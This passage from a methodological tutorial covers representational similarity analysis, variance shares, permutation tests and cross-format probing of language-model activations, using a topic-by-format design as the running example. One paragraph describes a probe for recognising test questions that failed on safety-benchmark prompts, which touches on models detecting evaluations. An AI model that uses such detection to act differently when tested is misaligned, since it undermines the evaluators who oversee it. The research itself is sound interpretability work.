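The four cell averages from the worked example form six pairs:

| Pair | Squared distance | Topic prediction | Format prediction |
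|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking steps, cooking letter** | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| **Tax steps, tax letter** | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooking steps, tax steps** | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooking letter, tax letter** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooking steps, tax letter** | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cooking letter, tax steps** | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 0.75 for format and −0.32 for topic. Topic does have an effect, accounting for 18% of the variance among these averages, but its correlation is negative because two different cells on the same topic must differ in format, which has the larger effect. The format and topic predictions have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. This problem is smaller in the 120-text plan, where that correlation is −0.20 for the 24 cell averages and −0.03 for the individual texts.

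Regression on both predictions at once separates their contributions. For the six pairs, the best fit is

$$\text{squared distance} = 4 + 2\,T + 14\,F$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the topic and format predictions. The weight for topic is now positive. Among pairs that differ in format, those that also differ in topic are farther apart by 2 on average.

Regression works best with squared distances because they add up across sets of features. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, note that if a representation places several sets of features side by side, each with its own weight, its squared distances are a weighted sum of the squared distances for each set. Unsquared distances and ranks don't have this property.

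### How distances relate to variance shares

The mean squared distance is 18 for pairs that share only topic, 6 for pairs that share only format and 20 for pairs that share neither. In a two-by-two table, these means depend on the squared lengths of the topic effect $\alpha$, the format effect $\beta$ and the interaction $\gamma$:

$$18 = 4\left(\|\beta\|^2+\|\gamma\|^2\right),\qquad 6 = 4\left(\|\alpha\|^2+\|\gamma\|^2\right),\qquad 20 = 4\left(\|\alpha\|^2+\|\beta\|^2\right)$$

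Solving the equations gives 1 for topic, 4 for format and 0.5 for the interaction, the same values as the analysis of variance. Without an interaction, the mean for pairs that share neither topic nor format would equal the sum of the other two means. Here the sum is 24, which exceeds that mean by 4, and the difference comes entirely from the interaction.

The same calculation works for larger balanced designs. With $a$ topics and $b$ formats, the average squared length of the interaction is

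$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2ab}\left(D_{\text{topic}}+D_{\text{format}}-D_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

where each $D$ is the mean squared distance between cells that share only topic, only format or neither.

The regression weights also depend on the interaction. The topic weight of 2 equals $4(\|\alpha\|^2-\|\gamma\|^2)$, the dot product of the topic differences in the two formats. Without the interaction it would be 4. The weight alone therefore understates the topic effect whenever there is an interaction, and it is negative if the interaction is larger than the topic effect.

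With several texts per cell, the regression can include pairs that share both topic and format. This allows a third predictor, which is 1 only for pairs that differ in both. If the variance within each cell is 8, as before, squared distances between individual texts are larger by 16 on average, and the fit becomes $16 + 6T + 18F - 4TF$. The last weight measures the interaction. The squared distance between texts that differ in both topic and format is 4 smaller than the separate increases would suggest.

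For yes/no predictions in a balanced set, then, squared distances add no information about the three effects beyond the variance shares. RSA is more useful for graded hypotheses. A researcher might predict that gardening lies closer to cooking than to tax, or base the predictions on people's judgements of how similar the topics are. RSA also makes it easy to compare two layers or two models directly, by correlating their measured matrices.

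### Choosing a distance

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all dimensions. It is directly linked to variance shares, but a few very large dimensions can dominate it, so the choice between raw and standardised activations matters here too. Taking the square root doesn't change the rank correlation, because the pairs stay in the same order.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Angles depend on where the origin is, so cosine distance can be misleading when all activations share a large average. Suppose we add 100 to the second number in every cell average above. The Euclidean distances don't change, but all the cosine similarities now exceed 0.999. Cooking steps and cooking letters, the farthest pair by Euclidean distance, become the closest pair by cosine distance, because the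 format difference now lies almost along the shared average and barely affects the angle.

Schiekiera and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average vector at each layer before computing cosines. Even then, cosine distance can mislead for texts close to the average. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are close together, but they have the largest possible cosine distance because they point in opposite directions. Cosine is a reasonable choice if the vectors' lengths vary for reasons unrelated to the study. Otherwise, Euclidean distance on centred activations is easier to interpret.

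Cross-validated distance applies the split-half correction to distances. It is the dot product of the difference between two cells in one half of the texts and the same difference in the other half:

$$d(x,y) = (x_1-y_1)\cdot(x_2-y_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are one cell's averages in the two halves, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the other cell's averages. As with variance shares, the researcher should keep any negative estimates.

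Noise often adds more to some distances than to others, which can change their expected order, so even a rank correlation may need the correction. Suppose each cell has four texts and the variance within cells is 8, of which 6 comes from differences between content items. Noise then adds 4 to the squared distance between cells with different items. If cells on the same topic share their items, noise adds only 1 to the distance between them, because the differences between items cancel out. Cells on the same topic would then appear much closer together even if the model represented neither topic nor format. Schütt and colleagues warn that uncorrected distances can reflect the structure of the experiment in this way. Keeping all versions of an item in the same half removes the bias.

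Some versions of this distance also rescale the dimensions by their noise. In the brain data that Schütt and colleagues analysed, dividing each measurement channel by the standard deviation of its noise was always better than not rescaling. This may not hold for language models, because their "noise" is real variation between texts, and the model may still use a dimension that varies a lot within cells.

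### The highest score a yes/no prediction can reach

A rank correlation of 0.6 may be close to the maximum possible when the prediction is yes/no. Such a prediction divides pairs of texts into two groups and gives no order within either, while the measured distances usually have a complete order, so the two can't match perfectly.

To find the maximum, let $p$ be the share of pairs predicted to be alike, and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. With many pairs and no ties among the measured distances, the ranks have a variance of 1/12. In the best case, every pair predicted to be alike is closer than every other pair. The pairs predicted to be alike then occupy the ranks from 0 to $p$ and average $p/2$, while the others average $(1+p)/2$. The gap between these averages is 1/2 for any $p$.

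The covariance between a yes/no variable and the ranks is $p(1-p)$ times this gap, and the standard deviation of the yes/no variable is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The highest possible correlation is therefore

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{1/12}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This ceiling is highest, at 0.87, when half of the pairs are alike. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) deals with a related limit in data with many zeros, where ties also keep the coefficient from covering its full range.

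A factor with more levels has a lower ceiling, because a smaller share of text pairs match on it. In the 120-text plan, 16.0% of pairs share one of the six topics, so the ceiling for topic is 0.63. For the four formats, 24.4% of pairs match and the ceiling is 0.74. A score of 0.60 would therefore be about 95% of the maximum for topic but only 81% for format. This means raw scores can't be compared between factors with different numbers of levels, in new experiments or published ones.

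Dividing each score by its ceiling makes the comparison fairer, but the results are still not shares of anything, and topic and format can't both reach their ceilings in the same layer. The mean squared distances or the variance shares are better for finding out which effect is larger.

Ties cause another problem when a yes/no prediction is compared with a graded one. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) simulated data from a known set of distances and tested several predictions, including the true one. With Spearman's correlation, two simplified yes/no predictions scored significantly higher than the true one. With Kendall's $\tau_A$, a rank correlation that gives no credit for ties, the true prediction scored highest. Kendall's $\tau_A$ is therefore the better measure for comparing "same topic" with a graded scale of how closely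 topics are related. But its score for a yes/no prediction also has a ceiling, $2p(1-p)$, which is only 0.27 for topic and 0.37 for format in the 120-text plan.

### Testing whether a score could be due to chance

The 7,140 distances all come from 120 texts, so they are not independent. Rewriting one text changes 119 of them. A standard significance test that assumed independence would give a correlation of 0.03 a p-value of about 0.01, which would make a negligible correlation look reliable.

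A permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling the topic labels among the texts. After each shuffle, the researcher rebuilds the predicted matrix and recalculates its correlation with the unchanged measured distances. If 49 of 9,999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (49 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.005. Shuffling individual entries in the matrix instead would again treat every pair as independent. Nili and colleagues point out that six stimuli have only 720 possible orders, and their software requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

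When shuffling topic labels, a researcher should exchange them only between texts in the same format, such as two letters. Otherwise, the shuffle also changes how often each topic appears in each format, with consequences that depend on whether the set of texts is balanced.

In the earlier example, 68.4% of the cooking texts are numbered steps and 68.4% of the tax texts are letters. Even if topic had no effect, the average cooking text and the average tax text would have a squared distance of about 2.2 because their formats differ. An unrestricted shuffle would break the link between topic and format, so the shuffled labels would usually produce a smaller difference, and the test could report an effect of topic that doesn't exist. Shuffling within formats preserves the imbalance, so the shuffled labels produce the same spurious difference and the test accounts for it.

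In a balanced set, an unrestricted shuffle can instead make a real effect of topic harder to detect. Each topic starts with five letters, but after shuffling, one might have eight and another two. If format has a strong effect, this imbalance makes the shuffled scores vary more, so the real score is less likely to fall outside their range.

If the white sauce recipe appears in all four formats, its versions share a topic and will probably have similar activations. Pairs of these versions can raise the topic score even if the model represents only the particular dish. In the 120-text plan, 180 of the 900 pairs that share only topic are two versions of the same item. The researcher can leave these pairs out, and should move all four versions of an item together when shuffling. The formats stay balanced because every item has one version in each.

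A permutation test can't show that topic fits better than format. Nili and colleagues explain that it simulates the case where a prediction is unrelated to the distances, while comparing two predictions requires simulating the case where both fit equally well. For brain data, they prefer to test the difference between the two scores across at least 12 people. A study of one language model has no such group, so the researcher has to use their alternative for small groups, the bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of stimuli from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both scores each time. Nili and colleagues consider it reasonable but slightly optimistic, so they advise a strict significance threshold. Schütt and colleagues exclude any pair made up of a stimulus and its own copy, because its distance of zero would make every prediction appear to fit better.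 When versions share content, the researcher should again draw whole items. Even then, the result applies only to other items on the same six topics, and six topics are too few to say much about topics in general.

### Different systems that look alike

Schütt and colleagues consider a test against zero easy to pass. Physically similar stimuli tend to have similar representations in almost any system, so even a poor hypothesis often gets a positive score. For texts, comparing only how often each word appears would place most recipes near one another. A significant topic score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents topic as more than shared vocabulary.

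Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) make a stronger criticism in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They argue that confounds among the stimuli can produce high scores between systems that work in very different ways. In their first study, they simulated two systems that received the same objects, each described by two numbers. One system's similarities depended on the straight-line distance between objects, and the other's on the angle between them.

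With birds and bicycles as stimuli, objects close in distance were also close in angle, and the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. With dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer matched, and the correlation was low. The systems were the same in both cases, so the correlation depended partly on the stimuli. The researchers constructed this example to show that the problem is possible, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is. But they also report it in artificial neural networks and in recordings from primate and human brains.

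In the collection of recipes in steps and tax advice in letters, a model that represented only topic and a model that represented only format could have identical similarity matrices. In the crossed set of 120 texts, the matrices predicted for these two models have a correlation of −0.03, so the models would be easy to tell apart.

Crossing topic with format doesn't separate topic from other things that go with it, such as vocabulary. One remedy is to add a matrix to the regression for each rival explanation, such as word overlap or difference in length. If the topic weight falls to zero once word overlap is included, the score gives no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. If the weight stays above zero, vocabulary could still explain it, because a crude measure of overlap may miss related words such as "simmer" and "boil".

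A more general remedy is to test a second set of texts with different confounds. In the study of birds and bicycles, the false match became apparent only when the stimuli changed. If the cooking texts in the first set all mention butter and flour, those in the second could be about sharpening knives and choosing pans.

### Equivalent systems that look different

The reverse error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two codes can carry the same information equally well and still produce different similarity matrices.

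The simplest example has four artificial neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle. Whatever the rotation, a linear formula recovers the direction perfectly from the four responses.

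Four stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can produce different distance matrices depending on the neurons' preferred directions. If those directions match the stimuli, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron and all six pairs have a squared distance of 2, so the matrix shows no structure. If the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons and shares one with each of its neighbours. The squared distance between neighbours falls to 1 while that between opposite stimuli remains 2, so the matrix shows a ring.

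The same ambiguity can affect variance shares. Suppose the four stimuli are, in order around the circle, cooking steps, cooking letters, tax letters and tax steps. Neighbours share either topic or format, and opposite stimuli share neither. The first arrangement of neurons splits the variance equally among topic, format and their interaction. The second splits it equally between topic and format, with no interaction. A linear formula can recover both topic and format from either arrangement, so a difference in the size of the interaction doesn't necessarily mean that a later layer could do anything different with the activations.

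Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found the effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two fixed rotations correlated at 0.76 with the size of the offset in the units' preferred angles. The offset was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how well the networks reconstructed the images.

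It is unclear how much this matters for topic and format. The effect shrinks when many broadly responding units cover the same range, but it can stay large if each unit responds narrowly or if training leaves only a few units active. The argument also requires a symmetry, in which rotating all the stimuli changes neither how common they are nor what the task demands. Topics have no obvious symmetry of this kind, because replacing cooking with tax changes which words are likely to come next, and a language model has to predict those words. The researchers also found that the matrices of standard image models changed with rotation, but they don't claim that the rotated versions were functionally equivalent.

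Fixing the measure itself is difficult because a distance that ignores a symmetry generally requires knowing the symmetry, and nobody has described the symmetries of ordinary text. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that an existing method by Cui and colleagues (2022), which removes similarity inherited from the stimuli, can't in general solve this problem. A practical check is to train the same model several times from different random starting points and measure how much the matrices vary among versions that perform equally well. A difference between two other models is worth explaining only if it is larger than that variation. This check is feasible for small models, but few researchers can retrain a large one even once.

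## What a large share of variance does and does not show

A factor's share of the variance depends partly on which topics and formats the researcher chose, and a model can represent a property strongly without relying on it more. So if format accounts for 75% of the variance among cell averages in a crossed experiment and topic accounts for 25%, it doesn't follow that format matters three times as much to the model.

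### How the choice of levels affects the share

Suppose a two-by-two set has no noise or interaction, and topic contributes 4 to the variance among cell averages while format contributes 12. Topic's share is then 4/16, or 25%. Replacing the two topics with a pair whose activations lie twice as far apart, perhaps cooking and tax instead of cooking and gardening, raises topic's contribution to 16, because variance grows with the square of distance. Topic's share rises to 16/28, or 57%, and format's falls from 75% to 43%, although neither the model nor the formats have changed.

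Published studies can use formats that differ far more than a letter and a list do. Yuan and Su compared six forms, including Chinese and Python. Modus ponens appears as three English sentences about rain and wet ground, and as a short Python function that shares almost no tokens with them. Their finding that raw activations group by form is therefore weak evidence about how a model would group letters and FAQs in English.

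A researcher interested only in these topics and formats can report the shares as they are. To make a claim about topics in general, a researcher needs to sample topics from a stated population. For example, the researcher could take the 24 web topics of Wettig and colleagues, remove any that don't suit every format, and draw six of the rest at random.

Sampling introduces a small bias of its own. If all the topics in the population have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, then $a$ topics drawn at random have an average variance of

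$$\frac{a-1}{a}\,\sigma^2$$

around their own mean. Two topics therefore show half of the population's variance, and six show five sixths. If topic and format vary equally in their populations, a study with two topics and six formats would put topic at about 37.5%. Multiplying each factor's contribution by $a/(a-1)$, with $a$ as its number of levels, corrects this.

Reporting the contributions themselves also helps. If topic and format contribute 4 and 12 in one study and 16 and 12 in the other, a reader can see that only topic's contribution changed. To compare layers or models, the researcher can divide the contributions by the variance within cells.

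The best check is to repeat the experiment with other topics and formats. An easier one is to compute topic's share of variance in smaller parts of the existing data, since six topics and four formats contain 15 × 6 = 90 two-by-two tables. If the share ranges from 10% to 70% across those tables, the overall figure depends heavily on which topics and formats were chosen.

### An easy property and a hard one

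A share of variance measures only how far activations move when a property changes, even if the share holds across many levels. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether that distance reflects how much a network uses the property by training networks for which they already knew the answer.

Their simplest networks were trained to compute two properties of a string of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. Each property had its own output, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new examples. The two properties were independent in the data, as topic and format are in a crossed set.

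The researchers measured each property's share at the last layer before the outputs. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the activations from the property's value, then calculated $R^2$ on new examples. For a yes/no property, the regression predicts the average activation for each value. This $R^2$ is therefore the main effect's share of the total variance, which includes the variance within cells.

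A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%, although the network needed both equally. By shifting the activations along the direction for the hard property, the researchers could flip every answer about it without affecting the answers about the easy one, and the reverse also worked. The hard property's answers flipped after a smaller shift, as one would expect if its two values lie closer together.

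Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks learned the easy property almost immediately, and the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways, which produce different activations. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs, not just by the final yes-or-no answer. By this measure, the gap stayed large when networks learned both properties together but disappeared when they learned the hard one first.

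Rare properties also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Some of this is probably arithmetic, because a yes/no property present in a fraction $p$ of examples contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The same shift in activations therefore explains only 36% as much variance at 10% prevalence as at 50%. Balancing the texts removes this effect, but not the effect of how often each property appeared in the model's training data.

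The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read a string of letters and report eight properties of it in sequence. Properties reported earlier generally explained more variance in the part of the network that writes the output, while properties that depended on more letters tended to explain more in the part that reads the input. With English sentences, sentence structure dominated the reading part, and the identity of particular nouns dominated just before the output. The researchers suggest the nouns dominated because they had many possible values, while most of the other properties had two or three.

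The property that is easier to learn isn't always represented more strongly. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first, and adding other objects to the image reversed this difference. Certain training methods also reversed the gap in the small networks. These were all small models trained on artificial classification tasks, so the experiments show that a property's share of the variance can differ from how much the model uses it, but not how large that difference is in a large language model.

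### Consequences for similarity analyses

Distances between activations depend mostly on whatever has the most variance, so representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares those distances, mostly reflects it too. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained on both an easy and a hard property. Its similarity pattern was close to that of a network trained only on the easy property and very different from that of a network trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard property did not look especially similar to one another.

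Crossing the factors does not fix this, because the properties in these experiments were already independent. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave much the same results. Ignoring variance would be no better, since most directions in such a network are noise and at most two can affect its two outputs. Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose the directions to alter with methods that favour high variance, so they may never test low-variance directions.

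Probes have a related problem. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. If topic and format are confounded in a probe's training set, the probe may well rely on whichever has more variance.

The 2025 paper doesn't reject similarity analysis. The easy property did affect the network's answers, and the two networks looked alike partly because they shared a computation. But such an analysis can be incomplete, correctly showing that a model represents format while missing something else that the output depends on.

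A simple argument shows why variance can't measure use by itself. In a network with two linear layers, the output is $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is the input and $W_1x$ is the hidden activation. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)$$

so the hidden activations can change while the output stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose the topic and format directions are perpendicular, and stretch the format direction to three times its length. Format's contribution rises from 12 to 108 and its share from 75% to 96%. If the next layer's weights on that direction shrink to a third, the output is identical for every text.

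In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed that they could arrange the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network did. Solutions that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom, and the similarities between their activations have to reflect the task. In the solutions with the smallest weights, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, the variance along a hidden direction is proportional to how strongly that direction affects the output. This is the best theoretical case for using variance to judge a direction's importance, since developers usually penalise large weights in training. However, the proof covers only two-layer linear networks, and in the nonlinear networks of Lampinen and colleagues, two equally important outputs had very different shares of the variance.

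High similarity may be more informative than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that representations that were nearly identical by its measure almost always performed alike, but representations that performed alike often had low similarity. This is compatible with the misleading matches above, because a match can be close but not close enough to include a property with 5% of the variance.

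### Evidence from language models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared how much dimensions vary with how much the model uses them in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In later layers, one to five dimensions largely determined the cosine similarity between tokens. Removing a single dimension from BERT's eleventh layer changed the similarities so much that the new values explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. The researchers then set each dimension to zero in turn and found that those that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. These dimensions were also strongly correlated with punctuation and a token's position, both of which can differ between formats.

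Directions with little variance can strongly affect a language model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), keeping only the eight directions with the most variance in GPT-2's middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 of the 768 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, and perplexity was still 145. These results show that the model needs the low-variance directions, but they don't show that the high-variance ones are unimportant. Salfati also found that small pushes of equal size along different directions changed the predictions by about the same amount on average. If that holds for larger changes too, a factor that moves activations further should usually have more effect on the output.

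Two other results support a link between variance and use. *From Stories to Features* (2026) followed about 1,000 directions through a model and found that those with more variance shrank less in the middle layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, to get a direction that separates languages. Adding that direction to the activations of several models reliably changed the language they wrote in. Language is an extreme case, though, since nearly every word of the output depends on it.

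*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports the closest test to crossing topic with format. Blum, Filippova and colleagues trained small transformers on facts about invented people, such as where someone was born, in two artificial "languages". Each language was a set of templates made of random words, so the experiment effectively crossed facts with formats, except that most facts appeared in only one language. The models learned every fact in the language they had seen it in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

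Models transferred a fact well between languages when their activations for it were similar in both, with a correlation of 0.97 between similarity and accuracy. Models with separate activations for each language transferred facts poorly, so in these models a strong effect of format on activations was a sign of a real failure.

The separation grew when the researchers made some answers more common in one language, which made the language a useful clue. It shrank when they split the text into characters instead of words, which made the language harder to recognise. Both results fit the prediction that properties which are easy to read and useful early in training take up more variance. The language remained detectable in the activations even after the models had learned the facts and no longer needed it as a clue. So the variance partly reflected the history of training, but it was also associated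 with a difference in behaviour.

### Whether format's share exceeds its importance

Format has several features that raised a property's share of the variance in these experiments. A digit at the start of a line or the word "Dear" is often enough to identify the format, and the format affects tokens throughout the text. A model probably also learns these marks early. Format could therefore account for a large share of the variance without mattering more to the output than topic does.

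This explanation is plausible but easy to overstate. A single word such as "butter" can reveal the topic just as quickly. A property that is easy to read may also be essential. For example, a model that has seen "1." and "2." needs the format to predict "3.".

Two tests could provide evidence against the explanation. A researcher could measure how accurately a simple classifier identifies topic and format from five tokens drawn at random from each text. If topic is just as easy to identify, ease can't explain why format has the larger share. The researcher could also remove the digits and greetings, leaving formats that a reader can recognise only from longer stretches of text. If format's share barely falls, the digits and greetings contributed little to it.

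The strongest evidence that format's large share of variance reflects its importance for an output would be that swapping the format part of an activation changes that output more than swapping the topic part, roughly in proportion to their variance. The result could differ between outputs, since format may largely determine the next punctuation mark while topic determines the next noun.

### The untrained network as a baseline

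Some of format's share of the variance may not depend on anything the model learned. All the letters contain "Dear" and all the numbered texts contain "1.", so almost any way of turning tokens into vectors will give texts in the same format somewhat similar vectors. A researcher can measure this effect by repeating the analysis on the same texts with several models that have the same architecture but different random weights.

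*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison throughout interpretability research. The title refers to a study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon's brain scan. Similarly, a probe trained on the activations of a BERT model with entirely random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. A test against chance would have counted this as a success, so the paper argues that researchers should test against the random network instead.

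In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for dimensions that respond to particular concepts scored 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained versions of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. Chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between the input vectors that survive the random layers.

One baseline is a completely random model, in which "simmer" is no closer to "boil" than to "invoice", so topic's share of variance reflects only repeated tokens. Another keeps the trained input vectors and randomises the layers above them, which also preserves the similarities between related words. Any topic effect beyond this second baseline must come from what the layers have learned.

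Untrained models can also look similar to one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models using a score that is 1 when two models have the same similarity pattern. Pairs of untrained models averaged 0.864, while pairs of trained models averaged 0.612, so two models with matching patterns have not necessarily learned the same thing. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that the last-token activations of different texts move closer together as they pass through the layers of an untrained transformer. This may be one reason untrained models look alike. Shares of variance don't show this shrinkage because they always add up to 100%, which is another reason to report absolute contributions as well.

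Suppose format accounts for 30% of the variance in the untrained model and 32% in the trained one, while topic rises from 5% to 25%. Learning is clearly needed to explain topic's share, but not format's. The difference of two percentage points doesn't measure how much the model learned about format, because the two percentages have different totals and training may have replaced the original differences with more useful ones. The trained model may also still use format despite the high baseline. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier could decode the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained network still relied on that property for one of its two outputs.

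## Testing transfer across formats and intervening on the model

Variance shares describe how a model arranges its activations. They don't show whether a single rule for reading topic works in every format, or whether the model's output depends on the information that rule uses. Researchers test whether the rule transfers by training a probe on some formats and trying it on another. They test whether the output depends on that information by changing activations while the model runs.

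### Training on some formats and testing on another

In the 120-text plan, a researcher could train a probe to recognise the six topics in letters, FAQs and forum posts, then test it on numbered steps. Leaving out each format in turn gives four scores. For format, the researcher could train a probe to recognise the four formats in five topics, then test it on the sixth.

An ordinary probe test uses new texts from the same cells as the training texts. A stricter test evaluates the classifier on conditions that were absent from its training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* calls this cross-condition generalisation.

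A probe can do well within every format and still fail to transfer between formats. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes a brain-imaging study in which people made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one brain region, classifiers could identify the gesture both when people made it and when they watched it, but a classifier trained on one activity failed on the other. The region may contain separate groups of neurons for making and watching.

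The two-by-two example from the analysis of variance shows another way a probe can fail on a new format. Among texts written as numbered steps, the average cooking text lies at (1.5, 2.5) and the average tax text at (−1.5, 1.5). The difference is (3, 1), so a simple probe computes $3x + y$ for a text at $(x, y)$. Cooking scores 7 and tax scores −3, and the probe labels anything above the midpoint of 2 as cooking. Among texts written as letters, cooking scores −1 and tax scores −3. The probe labels both as tax, so it does no better than guessing. But cooking still scores higher than tax, so the direction transfers and only the cutoff is wrong.

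Subtracting each format's average before testing corrects the cutoff if every format has the same mix of topics. The researcher can also report the AUC, the chance that a random cooking text scores higher than a random tax text. It doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The letters' scores differ by 2, which is the dot product of the topic differences in the two formats. A large enough interaction makes this product negative, as happened with the colours Shu studied, and the probe then does worse than guessing.

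Transfer can succeed even when topic is represented differently in the two formats. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, suggest comparing the result with the value expected if the two topic directions were identical. In the example, the squared distance between topics is 10 in steps and 2 in letters. If the topic differences pointed the same way, their dot product would be the geometric mean of these distances, $\sqrt{10 \times 2} \approx 4.5$. The actual value is 2, so they match only partly. An older method uses the smaller squared distance as the benchmark, which is also 2 here, so the match would wrongly appear complete. The newer benchmark works for cross-validated distances but not for classifier accuracy.

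A probe can also transfer across formats because the texts share vocabulary, so its score is informative only if it is higher than the scores of both a word-count classifier and a probe trained on an untrained network's activations.

A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe trained on one format relies on whatever separates the topics best in that format and may ignore dimensions that work slightly less well but work in every format. Training on several formats makes this less likely. Kaplan and colleagues also recommend reporting transfer in both directions, because the results can differ. In one study they review, a classifier trained on imagined actions recognised performed ones, but a classifier trained on performed actions failed to recognise imagined ones.

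The training set should not include a format that closely resembles the omitted one. If the FAQs number their questions, for example, training on them exposes the probe to numbered text. Kaplan and colleagues raise this objection to a study that trained classifiers on three of four formats: spoken names, sounds, printed names and photographs. Whichever format the study left out, the training data still included another format presented to the same sense, hearing or sight.

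Devbunova's improved probe for recognising test questions was not evaluated this way, because its training and evaluation texts came from the same four cells. She did try it on 920 safety-benchmark prompts that were not in the training data, and it labelled none of them as tests. Those prompts imitate harmful requests from real users, so they may be an unfair example, but the result is a reason to doubt that the probe recognises tests in general.

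Transfer can depend on an instruction even when it is the same in training and testing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false arithmetic statements and tested them on factual ones. Without instructions, a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred very well, but one trained on another transferred weakly. Asking the model to judge whether the statements were true noticeably improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Researchers should therefore report any wording placed around the texts, even if it never varies.

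### Keeping the same content out of training and test sets

As with the word-count baseline, all versions of an item must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a topic probe could succeed by detecting white sauce, and a format probe could score too low because the same content had a different format label in training.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both kinds of error in its earlier version, which used pairs of replies, one preferred by people and one rejected. One probe was trained on the difference between the two replies, and its test set contained exact negatives of its training examples. It scored 84.5%, partly because a correct answer for an example guaranteed a correct answer for its negative. Another probe classified single replies, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Since partners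 shared a conversation but had opposite labels, this probe scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored above chance once both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the same problem with pairs of passages, one of which contradicted what the model had learned. Accuracy at one layer was 24% when the split separated the two passages in each pair and 56% when it kept them together. A score well below chance is therefore a useful warning sign, but there is no such sign when scores are inflated.

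The size of the error varies. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognise categories of words in a small model, and 37% of the relevant test words had another form of the same word in the probes' training set. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but one category fell to chance at every stage of the model's training. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect corrupted solutions to problems, keeping all versions of a problem together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Since researchers can't know the effect in advance, they should always split by content item.

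In the 120-text plan, the researcher can leave out one format and one item number at a time. Each round has 72 training texts and 6 test texts, and 20 rounds test every text once. For a format probe, leaving out one topic and one item number gives 30 rounds with 80 training texts and 4 test texts. This also keeps the training and test texts from sharing templates, so a probe can't classify a text about tax as a letter by matching its greeting to one from a cooking letter in the training set.

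Yuan and Su trained probes to identify their 18 reasoning concepts in one form and tested them on another. Average accuracy was between 33% and 60% in the five models, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But each of their 54 content items appears in all six forms, so the test examples could contain the same numbers or names as the training examples. Testing on items left out of training would show how much of the accuracy comes from the concepts.

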